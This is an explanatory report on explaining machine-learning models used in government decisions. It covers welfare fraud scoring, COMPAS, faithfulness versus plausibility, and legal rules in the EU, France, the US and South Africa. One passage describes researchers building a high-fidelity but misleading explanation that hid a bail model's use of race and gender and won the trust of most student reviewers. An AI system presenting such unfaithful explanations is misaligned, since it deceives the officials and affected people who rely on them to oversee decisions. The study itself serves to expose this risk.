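# Explainable AI for High-Stakes Government Decisions

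## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to show people how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Governments need it because they use such models in decisions about their citizens. A welfare office may score applications for signs of fraud, a court may consult a prediction of reoffending before it grants bail, and an employment service may ration training courses by each jobseeker's predicted chance of finding work. The person affected will often want to know why the decision was made, as will the official who has to sign the letter and sometimes a judge. They do not all mean the same thing by "why", and a fair amount of confusion comes from giving one of them an explanation that answers another's question.

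### From features to a flag

A model of this sort takes in facts about a case, called features, and puts out a number, called a score. One feature might be a late income report. To build the model, developers collect past cases with known outcomes and have software adjust the model until its scores fit those outcomes as well as possible. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and the office flags every case that scores above it.

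Amsterdam built a model like this to screen welfare applications, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* documents. It had 15 features. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, call the applicant in or visit the home. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee first checked whether the flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague then investigated it, and a third employee in another department made the decision.

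The threshold deserves more attention than it usually gets. More than half of the past cases in Amsterdam's training data were labeled "investigation worthy", while staff working without the model had flagged only about 7 percent of recipients. When the city ran the model live in 2023, it flagged too many people, and Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that investigated the model, suspects that the threshold was too low. A flagged applicant could not have learned this from any account of the model's 15 features. Explaining why an applicant scored 0.6 does not explain why 0.6 is enough to get somebody investigated, which only the people who set the threshold can answer.

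*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes a model that scored every welfare recipient in Rotterdam from 0 to 1. Officials ranked the recipients by score and referred the top 10 percent for investigation. Whether someone was flagged therefore depended on other people's scores as well as their own, so a person whose record had not changed could be passed over one year and investigated the next.

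A flag is also only one step towards a decision. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) traces the steps for an employment service. The jobseeker's features lead to a prediction, the prediction leads to a recommended treatment, such as a training course, and an official then chooses the actual treatment. Explaining the score covers only the first of these steps. In the last, the official can draw on information the model never had, such as an impression from an interview, and also on prejudice.

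### An invented benefits model

The following model is invented, and no office uses it. It is small enough to check by hand, which makes it a convenient test piece for comparing methods of explanation. It has three features, each of them 0 for no or 1 for yes:

- A = the applicant reported income late
- B = the applicant recently changed address
- C = the applicant received an overpayment earlier

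The formula is:

Score = 0.1 + 0.2 × C + 0.5 if A and B are both 1

The office flags applicants who score 0.5 or more. One applicant has A = B = C = 1, so her score is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the office flags her. The office sees only the three features and the score, not the formula.

### Interpretable models and black boxes

The model is a black box to that office, even though a schoolchild could follow it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term for a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The invented office's only problem is secrecy, while Rotterdam's was complexity. Rotterdam's model took 315 inputs and ran them through 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions about the person, with every tree correcting the errors of the trees before it. Each question is easy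 to follow, but the combined effect of as many as 4,500 of them is not. Braun and colleagues had the model file, the source code and the training data, and still had to run experiments to find out what the model did. For instance, to see how gender affected the score, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and compared the results person by person.

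An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how it reaches each output. EDPS (2025), the body that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a formula that prices a house at 100,000 euros, plus 50 for each square metre, 10,000 for each room, and 30,000 times a score for the postcode. A flat of 80 square metres with three rooms and a postcode score of 2 comes to 194,000 euros, and the owner can see how much each feature adds to the price. Most models are harder to classify. Rudin holds that there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability and that models lie on a spectrum. At one end are models whose variables a person can follow all together. At the other are models that only meet a sensible constraint, such as a score that may only rise as debts rise.

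The house-price formula explains the whole model, and the sum for one flat explains that flat's price. Researchers call the first a global explanation and the second a local one. For a black box, somebody has to produce each separately. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) write in *How do I fool you?* that a local explanation helps a person who reviews every output, while a global one helps an organisation check a model before letting it run without review. A local explanation can mislead a reader who treats it as global, because a fact that raised one applicant's score may not affect the next applicant's.

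Public bodies also use "explanation" for information that has little to do with how the model works. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, separates outcome-based explanations, which tell people what happened in a particular decision, from process-based ones, which cover the governance of the system across its design and deployment. A record of who approved the model and how they tested it is useful, but it would not tell the hypothetical applicant why she scored 0.8.

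### The explanation is a second object

When people can't interpret a model directly, they can use a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. EDPS gives the example of a neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. A tool called LIME slightly alters the input, records how the output changes, and draws a heat map of the regions that mattered. EDPS considers this helpful to radiologists who want to understand the model's reasoning. Rudin is more skeptical of similar maps. She shows two for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly identical. The maps show which part of the photograph matters, but not how the network uses it.

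Her broader objection applies to any explanation that is itself a stand-in model. The stand-in cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, the office could use it instead of the original. If the stand-in agrees with the original in 90 percent of cases, then 10 percent of the explanations are wrong, and the official cannot tell which ones.

Nor does agreement on outputs show that two models work the same way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The newsroom ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well use age and criminal history in a nonlinear way that a linear model cannot capture, in which case race, being correlated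 with both, would pick up the slack. If she is right, ProPublica described its own model and attributed the description to somebody else's. (This leaves untouched ProPublica's other finding, that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. That is a count of errors, and it needs no theory of how the tool works.)

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually did, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's real reasons. If it is plausible but unfaithful, they write,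 this may be the worst case. The judge would not realize that she lacks the model's real reasons, as she would if she had no explanation.

The American standards agency NIST uses a similar pair of concepts. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) calls for explanations to be "meaningful", so that the intended audience understands them, and to have "explanation accuracy", which is close to faithfulness. "Meaningful" matches plausibility less closely, since a person can understand an explanation without believing it. The paper also distinguishes explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. If a model flags an innocent person, the office can still give an accurate account of how that happened, and the person needs that account.

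Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately built a case in which an explanation hides what a bail model uses. They first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should use and which it should leave out. The students showed a clear preference for excluding race and gender, and they most wanted to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then trained a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted included. They made the model a readable set of rules so that they could show it to some of the participants, and they generated several explanations of it for the others. One explanation left out race and gender and included the two facts the model ignored, yet it agreed with the model on 98.2 percent of test cases.

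Among students who saw the model itself, 9.1 percent said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88 percent of those who saw the misleading explanation. In a third group, which saw an explanation that mentioned race and gender alongside the favoured facts, the figure was 10 percent, so the students seem to have reacted mainly to whether those two words appeared. Their written reasons also suggest this. The groups were tiny, with 41 people spread over four versions in this stage, and students answering an online question may not respond as judges would with a defendant in front of them. Still, a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, and it appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed only correlations.

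An explanation can agree with a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features that always take the same value, one permitted and one prohibited. The model answers yes whenever the prohibited feature is zero or more, and the explanation is that it answers yes whenever the permitted feature is zero or more. The two agree in every case, but the explanation gives the wrong feature. Features in real data seldom match perfectly, but many facts in government records are correlated, and a postcode can be a proxy for many others. Agreement between the outputs of an explanation and those of a model is usually called fidelity, and a vendor who quotes a high figure for it has not shown that the explanation is faithful to the model.

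People's opinions cannot show whether an explanation matches the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge this would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They are equally wary of evidence that explanations help people perform better. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights that looked meaningful, and their results would improve, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model decided. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats the benefit to the user as a separate quality, called utility, and assesses it alongside the other two.

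Rudin disagrees with Jacovi and Goldberg about how to address this. Rudin would have governments use interpretable models, which provide their own explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg respond that "inherently interpretable" is a claim someone has to verify. They cite attention weights, a component of many language models that researchers once read as a built-in explanation but later came to doubt. They also consider perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or type of case. The disagreement looks smaller for the kind of model a benefits office is likely to use. In the house-price formula, the explanation is the calculation itself, so it can't be unfaithful. Attention weights are only one part of a large calculation, so they give a limited view of how the model reached its output. If the office does use a black box, it needs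 a numerical threshold and a test for "faithful enough", and Jacovi and Goldberg leave both for the field to develop.

### Who is asking

An official who must decide a case needs to know when to follow the model and when to overrule it. That depends partly on why the model gave this particular score and partly on what the model leaves out, which explanations often omit. COMPAS, for example, does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to take that into account themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know about the omission. Tschiatschek and colleagues add that officials need to know the policy's purpose. An employment adviser with perfect predictions might assign courses to the people whose job prospects would improve most, and so undermine a ministry's additional aim of encouraging particular groups to retrain. The adviser in their example knows the labour market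 well but very little about algorithms, so a table of model weights would be little help.

The person affected by a decision may start with different questions. For *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 24 people recruited through a job agency and an apartment complex inhabited mainly by retirees. Each participant could question a researcher about an employment-prediction system or a health-monitoring wristband before deciding whether it should go into use. Those who thought the system risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it operated. A list of features and weights does not answer a question about intentions. But these participants were judging a system in general, and none of them had just lost a benefit. Someone who has will presumably also ask which facts the office held about her, whether they were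 correct, and what would have changed the result.

A persuasive account of a decision is of limited use to a court or an auditor, meaning someone who examines a system without having built or run it, unless they can test it against the model, the data and the records. Even the list of features can be in doubt. Braun and colleagues found age among the inputs of Rotterdam's model, but the city denies in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, that the algorithm processed age. Both may be true because the city rebuilt the model every year, so an auditor would have to establish which version scored which person.

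*Beyond Explanation* (2026), a paper on the evidence people need to hold algorithms to account, tabulates disputes over government benefits by degree of access to the system. It lists the outcome as "achieved" for all seven disputes with full access, including Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme and a Medicaid case in Idaho. Of the six with partial access, four were still ongoing. This pattern is consistent with access helping people win, but the causation may partly run the other way, since a strong case tends to attract the kind of inquiry that can force access to a system. Robodebt, for example, went before a royal commission, which can compel documents in a way that an individual claimant cannot. And in California, people locked out of unemployment payments by fraud screening got the lockouts reversed without any access to the system.

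## Finding out what the law requires to be explained

Countries differ on what a welfare office must tell the people its model flags. Some rules cover how the model works, and others cover only the final decision. A few courts have considered whether the person had a real chance to challenge the decision, rather than whether it was explained. The purpose of an explanation matters because a rule can serve one purpose well and be useless for another.

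### Why demand an explanation

The most practical reason to explain a decision is to find errors. South Africa's social security agency treated any money that arrived in a grant applicant's bank account as income, even money she was holding for somebody else. An applicant who knows this can see what went wrong.

People also need explanations to challenge decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) distinguishes mistakes caused by faulty data, missing information and bad reasoning. An office can deal with the first two by showing the applicant what it has on file. The third is harder, since an applicant may accept every fact in her file and still think the office drew the wrong conclusion. To argue that, she has to know how the office reached its conclusion from those facts.

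Finally, officials have to answer for the decisions they sign. An official who followed a black box can only blame the model, and if nobody knows why the model erred, it is hard to keep it from repeating the error.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

Some philosophers think this is the wrong thing to ask for. Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. If a black box diagnoses disease more accurately than an interpretable model, insisting on the interpretable one leaves some patients undiagnosed. The same argument applies to government. Suppose a black box would wrongly flag 100 claimants and the best interpretable model would wrongly flag 150. Choosing the interpretable model would put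 50 more people under investigation for the sake of an explanation that most of them might never read.

Buijsman sees in such arguments what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, the idea that a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough. Criminal trials are the usual example. The better versions of the argument require more than a good test score. Durán and Jongsma, who defend it for medicine, want experts to confirm that a model's output is a sensible indicator of the thing at issue, so a system that rated criminality from photographs of faces would fail no matter how well it scored on tests. Krishnan adds that an auditor can find discrimination without looking inside the model, by comparing results between groups.

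Scott Robbins often appears alongside these writers, but his argument in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) is different. He thinks that some decisions do need explaining, but that the duty attaches to the decision, not the model. The catch is that people can judge an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case they could write those considerations into ordinary software instead of using machine learning. This seems to overlook that an office may know late income reports are a legitimate consideration without knowing how much they should count. A model learns those weights from the data.

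One can accept London's view that only results matter and still reply that the model's accuracy is not the office's accuracy, because a person usually sees the score and then makes the decision. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent with help from a system that was right 86 percent of the time, largely because they kept their first answer in 72 percent of disagreements. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem in a study of 181 professional recruiters. Those with a more accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a less accurate one.

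This shows that accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman admits that most experiments with the usual kinds of explanation find little or no improvement in people's decisions, though he thinks explanations designed to make an output easier to check do better. He also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, the argument from results gives no reason to reject it.

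Other replies do not depend on results. Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to speak up for their own interests, which requires enough information to plan ahead and to seek redress afterwards. Vaassen argues that explanations let people keep shaping their lives according to their own goals. Lazar argues that a state using these systems exercises power over its citizens, who are entitled to hold it to account even when it uses that power well. A government could try to meet all three demands by publishing the system's goals, error rates and appeal procedures. Buijsman has proposed something similar, but he points out that it helps people to criticise the system as a whole and does little for someone with a complaint about her own case.

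London's argument applies better to some government decisions than to others. He limited it to fields where people lack knowledge of the underlying causes. Entitlement to a benefit is not such a field, because the legislature wrote down the conditions. If a model gets 95 percent of entitlements right, the people in the other 5 percent of cases still have a legal claim, and they need reasons to press it. The argument has more force when an office is choosing whom to inspect. The law seldom specifies whose file to open first, and a wrong flag puts the person through an unpleasant investigation but does not in itself take away the benefit.

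It also matters what the model is accurate at. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, economist Diane Coyle describes the algorithm that set British school grades during the pandemic. It gave most weight to reproducing each school's past results, which lowered the grades of the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. Small classes were exempt, which helped private schools. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly beforehand. Coyle concludes that explainability cannot settle a conflict between aims that politicians have left vague, and that accountability will mostly have to come from monitoring results. She seems right about the first part. The second fits this case, because the government abandoned the grades before it published the algorithm, so the protesters evidently did not need an explanation. But they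 could point to thousands of pupils who had received bad grades in the same week, and a single claimant with a strange refusal letter has no such pattern to show.

### The European Union: what was "actually applied"

The main European rule comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

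The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her uncreditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it supplied, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good. The explanation was unfaithful, in the sense used earlier, and it contradicted the result. The Vienna court that referred the case noted this contradiction and asked whether the right would mean anything if a company could simply send out false information.

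The Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the method used. A convincing account of how such scores generally work would not be enough, nor would a stand-in model that reached the same result in a different way.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The Court ruled out handing over a complex formula, and equally a detailed description of every step. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and for the applicant in the invented benefits model it might read as follows:

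- You scored 0.8, and we flag everyone who scores 0.5 or more.
- If you had reported your income on time, you would have scored 0.3.
- If you had not changed address, you would also have scored 0.3.
- If you had not received an overpayment, you would have scored 0.6, and we would still have flagged you.

An applicant can understand this without seeing the formula. A letter saying that the office gave the three facts equal weight would be shorter and sound just as reasonable, but it would be false.

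The applicant cannot tell the true letter from the false one. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had tried to solve this by listing what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The list included the data, the formula and the value assigned to the customer on each factor. It also included the scores that the same rule had produced over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account against other cases. These disclosures would help someone verify an explanation, whereas the Court's standard is written for someone who wants to understand one. An explanation short enough to understand will often leave out the detail needed to verify it.

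In practice, the checking therefore falls to regulators and judges. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its work. The Court ruled that a company that refuses disclosure because of trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR precludes a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A vendor's claim of secrecy therefore does not settle what a government office must disclose. The office would be wise to secure access to the model in the contract, because it cannot explain a model that the vendor won't let it examine.

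The right has a large gap, however, because it covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An office might think that it can avoid the right by having an employee approve each result. The Court narrowed this route in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the judgment as holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to give somebody a contract. But Amsterdam had three employees between the flag and the decision, and an applicant would struggle to prove how strongly each relied on the score. She might also have to persuade a court that opening an investigation affects her significantly enough for the right to apply.

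A separate EU directive of 2016, not the GDPR, governs police work on crime. The directive's right of access does not cover the logic of an automated decision.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act fills part of the gap. Article 86 lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the system's output, so it can apply even where an official makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those for judging eligibility for public benefits, recruiting and managing workers, and assisting police, border officials and courts. Article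 86 excludes one category on the list, critical infrastructure.

This right is broader than the GDPR right, but it may require less detail. Explaining "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" could mean explaining why the applicant scored 0.8, or only stating that a model scored the file, that a score above 0.5 sent it to an investigator, and that the investigator then decided. The article has no equivalent of the Court's phrase "actually applied", although judges would be unlikely to accept an explanation as meaningful once they knew it was false. The right is also subject to exceptions in EU or national law, which matter most in policing, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

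Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were to begin on 2 August 2026, but the member states were late in designating authorities and the technical standards were not ready. The EU's legislators adopted an amendment on 8 July 2026. The rules for systems on the Annex III list now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

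It is less clear whether Article 86 was postponed with them. The article is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, not the chapter on high-risk systems, so a claimant could argue that her right began in August 2026 as planned. The counterargument is that the right covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions establishing that category do not yet apply. The safer course is for an office to prepare its explanations now and for a claimant to rely on the GDPR where she can.

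Systems already in use have more time to comply. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. AKOS lists no change to that deadline among the amendment's new dates. If a city installed a benefits model in 2025 and doesn't significantly change its design, the people the model scores may not get the Act's protection until 2030.

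### France: no decisions by a model that rewrites itself

France had gone further than either EU rule for one class of decisions. Since 2017, a person who asks about an individual administrative decision involving an algorithm has been entitled to learn which data the authority processed, where they came from, what the processing did, and how far it contributed to the decision. The authority must also disclose the parameters applied to her case and, where relevant, their weights. The invented applicant would learn that the overpayment added 0.2 and that the late report and the change of address together added 0.5.

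In 2018 the French parliament allowed authorities to take more decisions by algorithm alone. Opponents brought the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution. In decision 2018-765 DC the Council upheld this part of the law, on conditions. The authority must keep control of the algorithm and of any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it processed her case. From this the Council drew a prohibition: an authority may not base an individual decision exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. (The EU's Court of Justice took a similar line on self-learning systems in its 2022 judgment on airline passenger data.)

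The Council was more concerned about models changing than about their complexity. A French authority could presumably rebuild its model every year, as Rotterdam did, if officials examined and approved each version before using it. It could not let the model adjust its weights after every case, because the rules that decided an applicant's case might no longer exist by the time she asked for an explanation. The prohibition does not rule out a fixed model with 500 decision trees, but the duty to explain in detail might, because the authority must be able to say how the trees treated the individual applicant.

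The Council also dealt with secrecy, more bluntly than the EU's Court of Justice later would. If an authority cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not take the decision by algorithm alone.

### American courts and secret formulas

The United States has no general statute like the GDPR. People who challenge a government algorithm there often rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts reached different results in two well-known cases on secret formulas.

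In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a six-year prison sentence. The sentencing judge had mentioned that COMPAS, the reoffending tool discussed earlier, rated Eric Loomis a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because the tool's owner kept the weights secret. The court ruled against him, reasoning that he had been able to check the answers and the criminal record that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

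The court attached conditions to the use of COMPAS scores. A report that contains a score must include a warning to the judge that the tool's owner has not disclosed how it weighs its factors, that scores are based on data about groups, and that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and must state the other factors that support the sentence.

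So Wisconsin requires an explanation of the sentence but not of the score. This resembles Robbins's position and is close to Buijsman's, which allows opaque systems in a supporting role if a human can explain the decision without referring to them. The human explanation is the weak point, because a judge who has seen "high risk" can nearly always find other factors to cite, and her reasons may then be plausible without being faithful to how she decided. Checking the inputs also gives less protection than it seems to. The invented applicant could confirm that all three facts about her were true and still not know that two of them count only in combination.

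Public school teachers in Houston did better in court. Their district rated them by comparing the growth in their pupils' test scores with a statistical expectation, and used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. The software company SAS calculated the ratings and kept its method secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, because without the data and formulas they had no meaningful way to check that their ratings were correct. The district had told teachers that it could not correct a single rating without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' ratings.

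The judge left the company's trade secrets protected. He wrote that if an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy of using it. A few months later, the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on ratings they could not verify.

The Houston teachers wanted something different from the letter that the EU's Court of Justice had in mind. They wanted to recalculate their ratings, which takes data, code and a statistician, so a reader-friendly summary would not have helped. The two American cases can be partly reconciled, since COMPAS was officially one factor among several, while a teacher could lose her job over a low rating. Neither case decides the law for the whole country. *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the Houston ruling was a trial judge's decision before trial, in a case that then settled.

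### Rules for American federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets requirements for federal agencies when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff, and provide human oversight. People affected should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases.

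The memorandum's minimum practices do not include explaining an output to the person it concerns. The 2024 memorandum it replaced required agencies to notify people of adverse decisions made with AI and strongly encouraged them to include an explanation. The Administrative Procedure Act, which is older and more general, still requires a federal agency that denies a written request to state its grounds briefly, whether or not it used a computer. "Our records indicate that you do not qualify" might be enough. Federal law is stricter with lenders, which must give specific reasons for refusing credit. The memorandum also does not cover states, cities and school districts, which run most of the offices that decide on welfare or hire teachers.

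### South Africa: easy to explain and still unlawful

The South African case is useful because the system was simple enough for a person to follow from input to output without a data scientist's help. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month to adults with almost no income. To verify what applicants declared, the agency searched government databases for signs of other income and asked banks how much money had come into applicants' accounts. If the deposits in a month exceeded 624 rand, the agency rejected the application.

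In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa nevertheless struck down both checks. The outdated databases still listed people long after they had stopped being students or receiving unemployment insurance. The bank check ignored what a deposit was for, so money held for a relative counted as income. Researchers at the University of Cape Town, whose work the challengers cited, had estimated a false rejection rate of 35 percent. The Treasury argued that the bank check was the most reliable test available for a grant on this scale and that an appeal could correct mistakes.

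But the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, so somebody rejected because of a 700-rand deposit could not show that the money belonged to her sister. The government conceded during the case that its appeal process was too narrow, and the judge removed the bar. He concluded that the checks served to save money by keeping eligible people out, which violated the constitutional rights to equality and social security.

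The case did not depend on a duty to explain, although South Africa's constitution gives people a right to written reasons for administrative decisions that harm them. The system would have been just as unlawful if the agency had sent every applicant a letter accurately stating the deposit and the limit. A right to an explanation is of little use to applicants who are not allowed to act on what they learn.

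Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the same risks will arise with AI, since many AI systems make automated decisions of this kind. That is plausible. He also attributes a drastic fall in successful applications to the digital process, and here some caution is in order. Approvals did drop from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when the new regulations came in. But those regulations also lowered the income limit from 595 rand to 350, which would have excluded many people under any procedure. (A later settlement raised the limit to 624.)

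The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported on 25 November that the court had not yet ruled. Under South African law, an appeal ordinarily suspends the order, so about 8 million recipients and everyone the agency has rejected are still waiting to learn which rules are valid.

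### The rules compared

The last column shows whether each rule demands a faithful explanation, an intelligible one, both or neither.

| Rule | What it demands | For whom | Faithfulness or intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | People subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects | Both, though the person may need a regulator or court to check the first |
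| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | People who consider themselves harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system; safest to assume from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2030 for older public systems | Intelligibility; faithfulness only by implication |
| French Constitutional Council, 2018-765 DC | A detailed account of how the authority processed the case; no self-revising algorithm as the sole basis | People subject to administrative decisions made by algorithm alone | Both |
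| *State v. Loomis* | Warnings about the score, and the judge's other reasons for the sentence | The sentencing judge (warnings) and the defendant (reasons) | Neither, as regards the score |
| *Houston Federation of Teachers* | A meaningful way to verify the score | Public employees who could lose their jobs because of it | Closest to faithfulness; a readable summary would not be enough |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing, monitoring, human oversight, and review or appeal where appropriate | People affected by high-impact AI in federal agencies | Neither |
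| South African grant judgment (under appeal) | Fair and reasonable checks, and an appeal that admits new evidence | Applicants for the grant | Neither |

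## Explaining security and diplomatic decisions

In security work, the demand for an explanation usually comes from inside the state, because the people affected may not know there is a decision to question. A welfare applicant who loses a benefit knows that somebody made a decision, but a traveller searched by border police may never learn that a model picked her out, and the target of an air strike is not notified. Those who ask for an explanation are usually the commander who approves a strike, the analyst who has to defend a judgement, the minister who answers for it, or the inspector or judge who checks it afterwards.

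### Why security decisions are harder to explain

Secrecy makes security and diplomatic decisions hard to explain. If only three people knew about a meeting, telling a suspect that the police know about it may expose the informant. The state can give its reasons to someone with clearance instead, but that person was not at the meeting and may not notice if the informant got the date wrong.

Opponents also adapt to what the state discloses. If the applicant in the invented benefits model learns that her late income report counted against her and reports on time in future, that is presumably what the office wants. A smuggler who learns that police stopped him because he paid cash for a one-way ticket will pay by card next time and keep smuggling. Disclosure does the most damage when a feature is only a sign of what the state cares about and is easy to change. This is a reason to keep some features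 secret, but a weak reason to keep all of them secret, because some features, such as past convictions, cannot be changed.

The events these models try to predict are also rare. Suppose that 100 of 10 million passengers are terrorists, and that a model catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 99 terrorists and about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in a thousand is right. An officer handling these flags needs to know what each one is based on. But a model trained on a few dozen attacks may have picked up coincidences, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would then report a coincidence. The next attack may also look nothing like the earlier ones. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, makes this point about military AI, whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict in conditions unlike those it was trained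 on.

When a commander under fire has only seconds to decide, most of the explaining has to happen earlier, when she learns what the system is good at, or later, when investigators reconstruct what it did.

### Screening air passengers

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with several of these problems in a case about air travel. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking records, including itineraries, payment details and baggage, to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares passengers with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria", which are patterns that the unit associates with terrorism or serious crime. An officer must review each match before the unit passes it on. A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive.

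In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court added that AI can be so opaque that nobody can tell why a program produced a match. The officer's review would then be pointless, and the passenger might lose her right to an effective remedy, especially the chance to show that the result was discriminatory.

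The express prohibition covers only systems that change themselves. As under the French rule, a government could therefore defend a model that it trains once, approves and then freezes. The argument from opacity would still apply to a frozen model, so the government's case would be much stronger if the reviewing officer could see which criteria a passenger had met.

The Court noted that officers rejected at least five out of six matches they reviewed in 2018 and 2019. It required member states to give officers clear and objective rules for this review, and to prefer the officer's conclusion to the software's. The criteria must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt.

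The judgment is most useful for its rules on who may see which information. During the administrative stage, the authorities need not reveal the criteria to the passenger, but she must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and she must be able to do the same except where state security is at risk. The authorities might therefore write to her that her booking matched a pattern from earlier smuggling cases and that an officer confirmed the match, while the judge would see the pattern itself. These rules do not help a passenger who never finds out that she was flagged.

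### What the EU AI Act excludes

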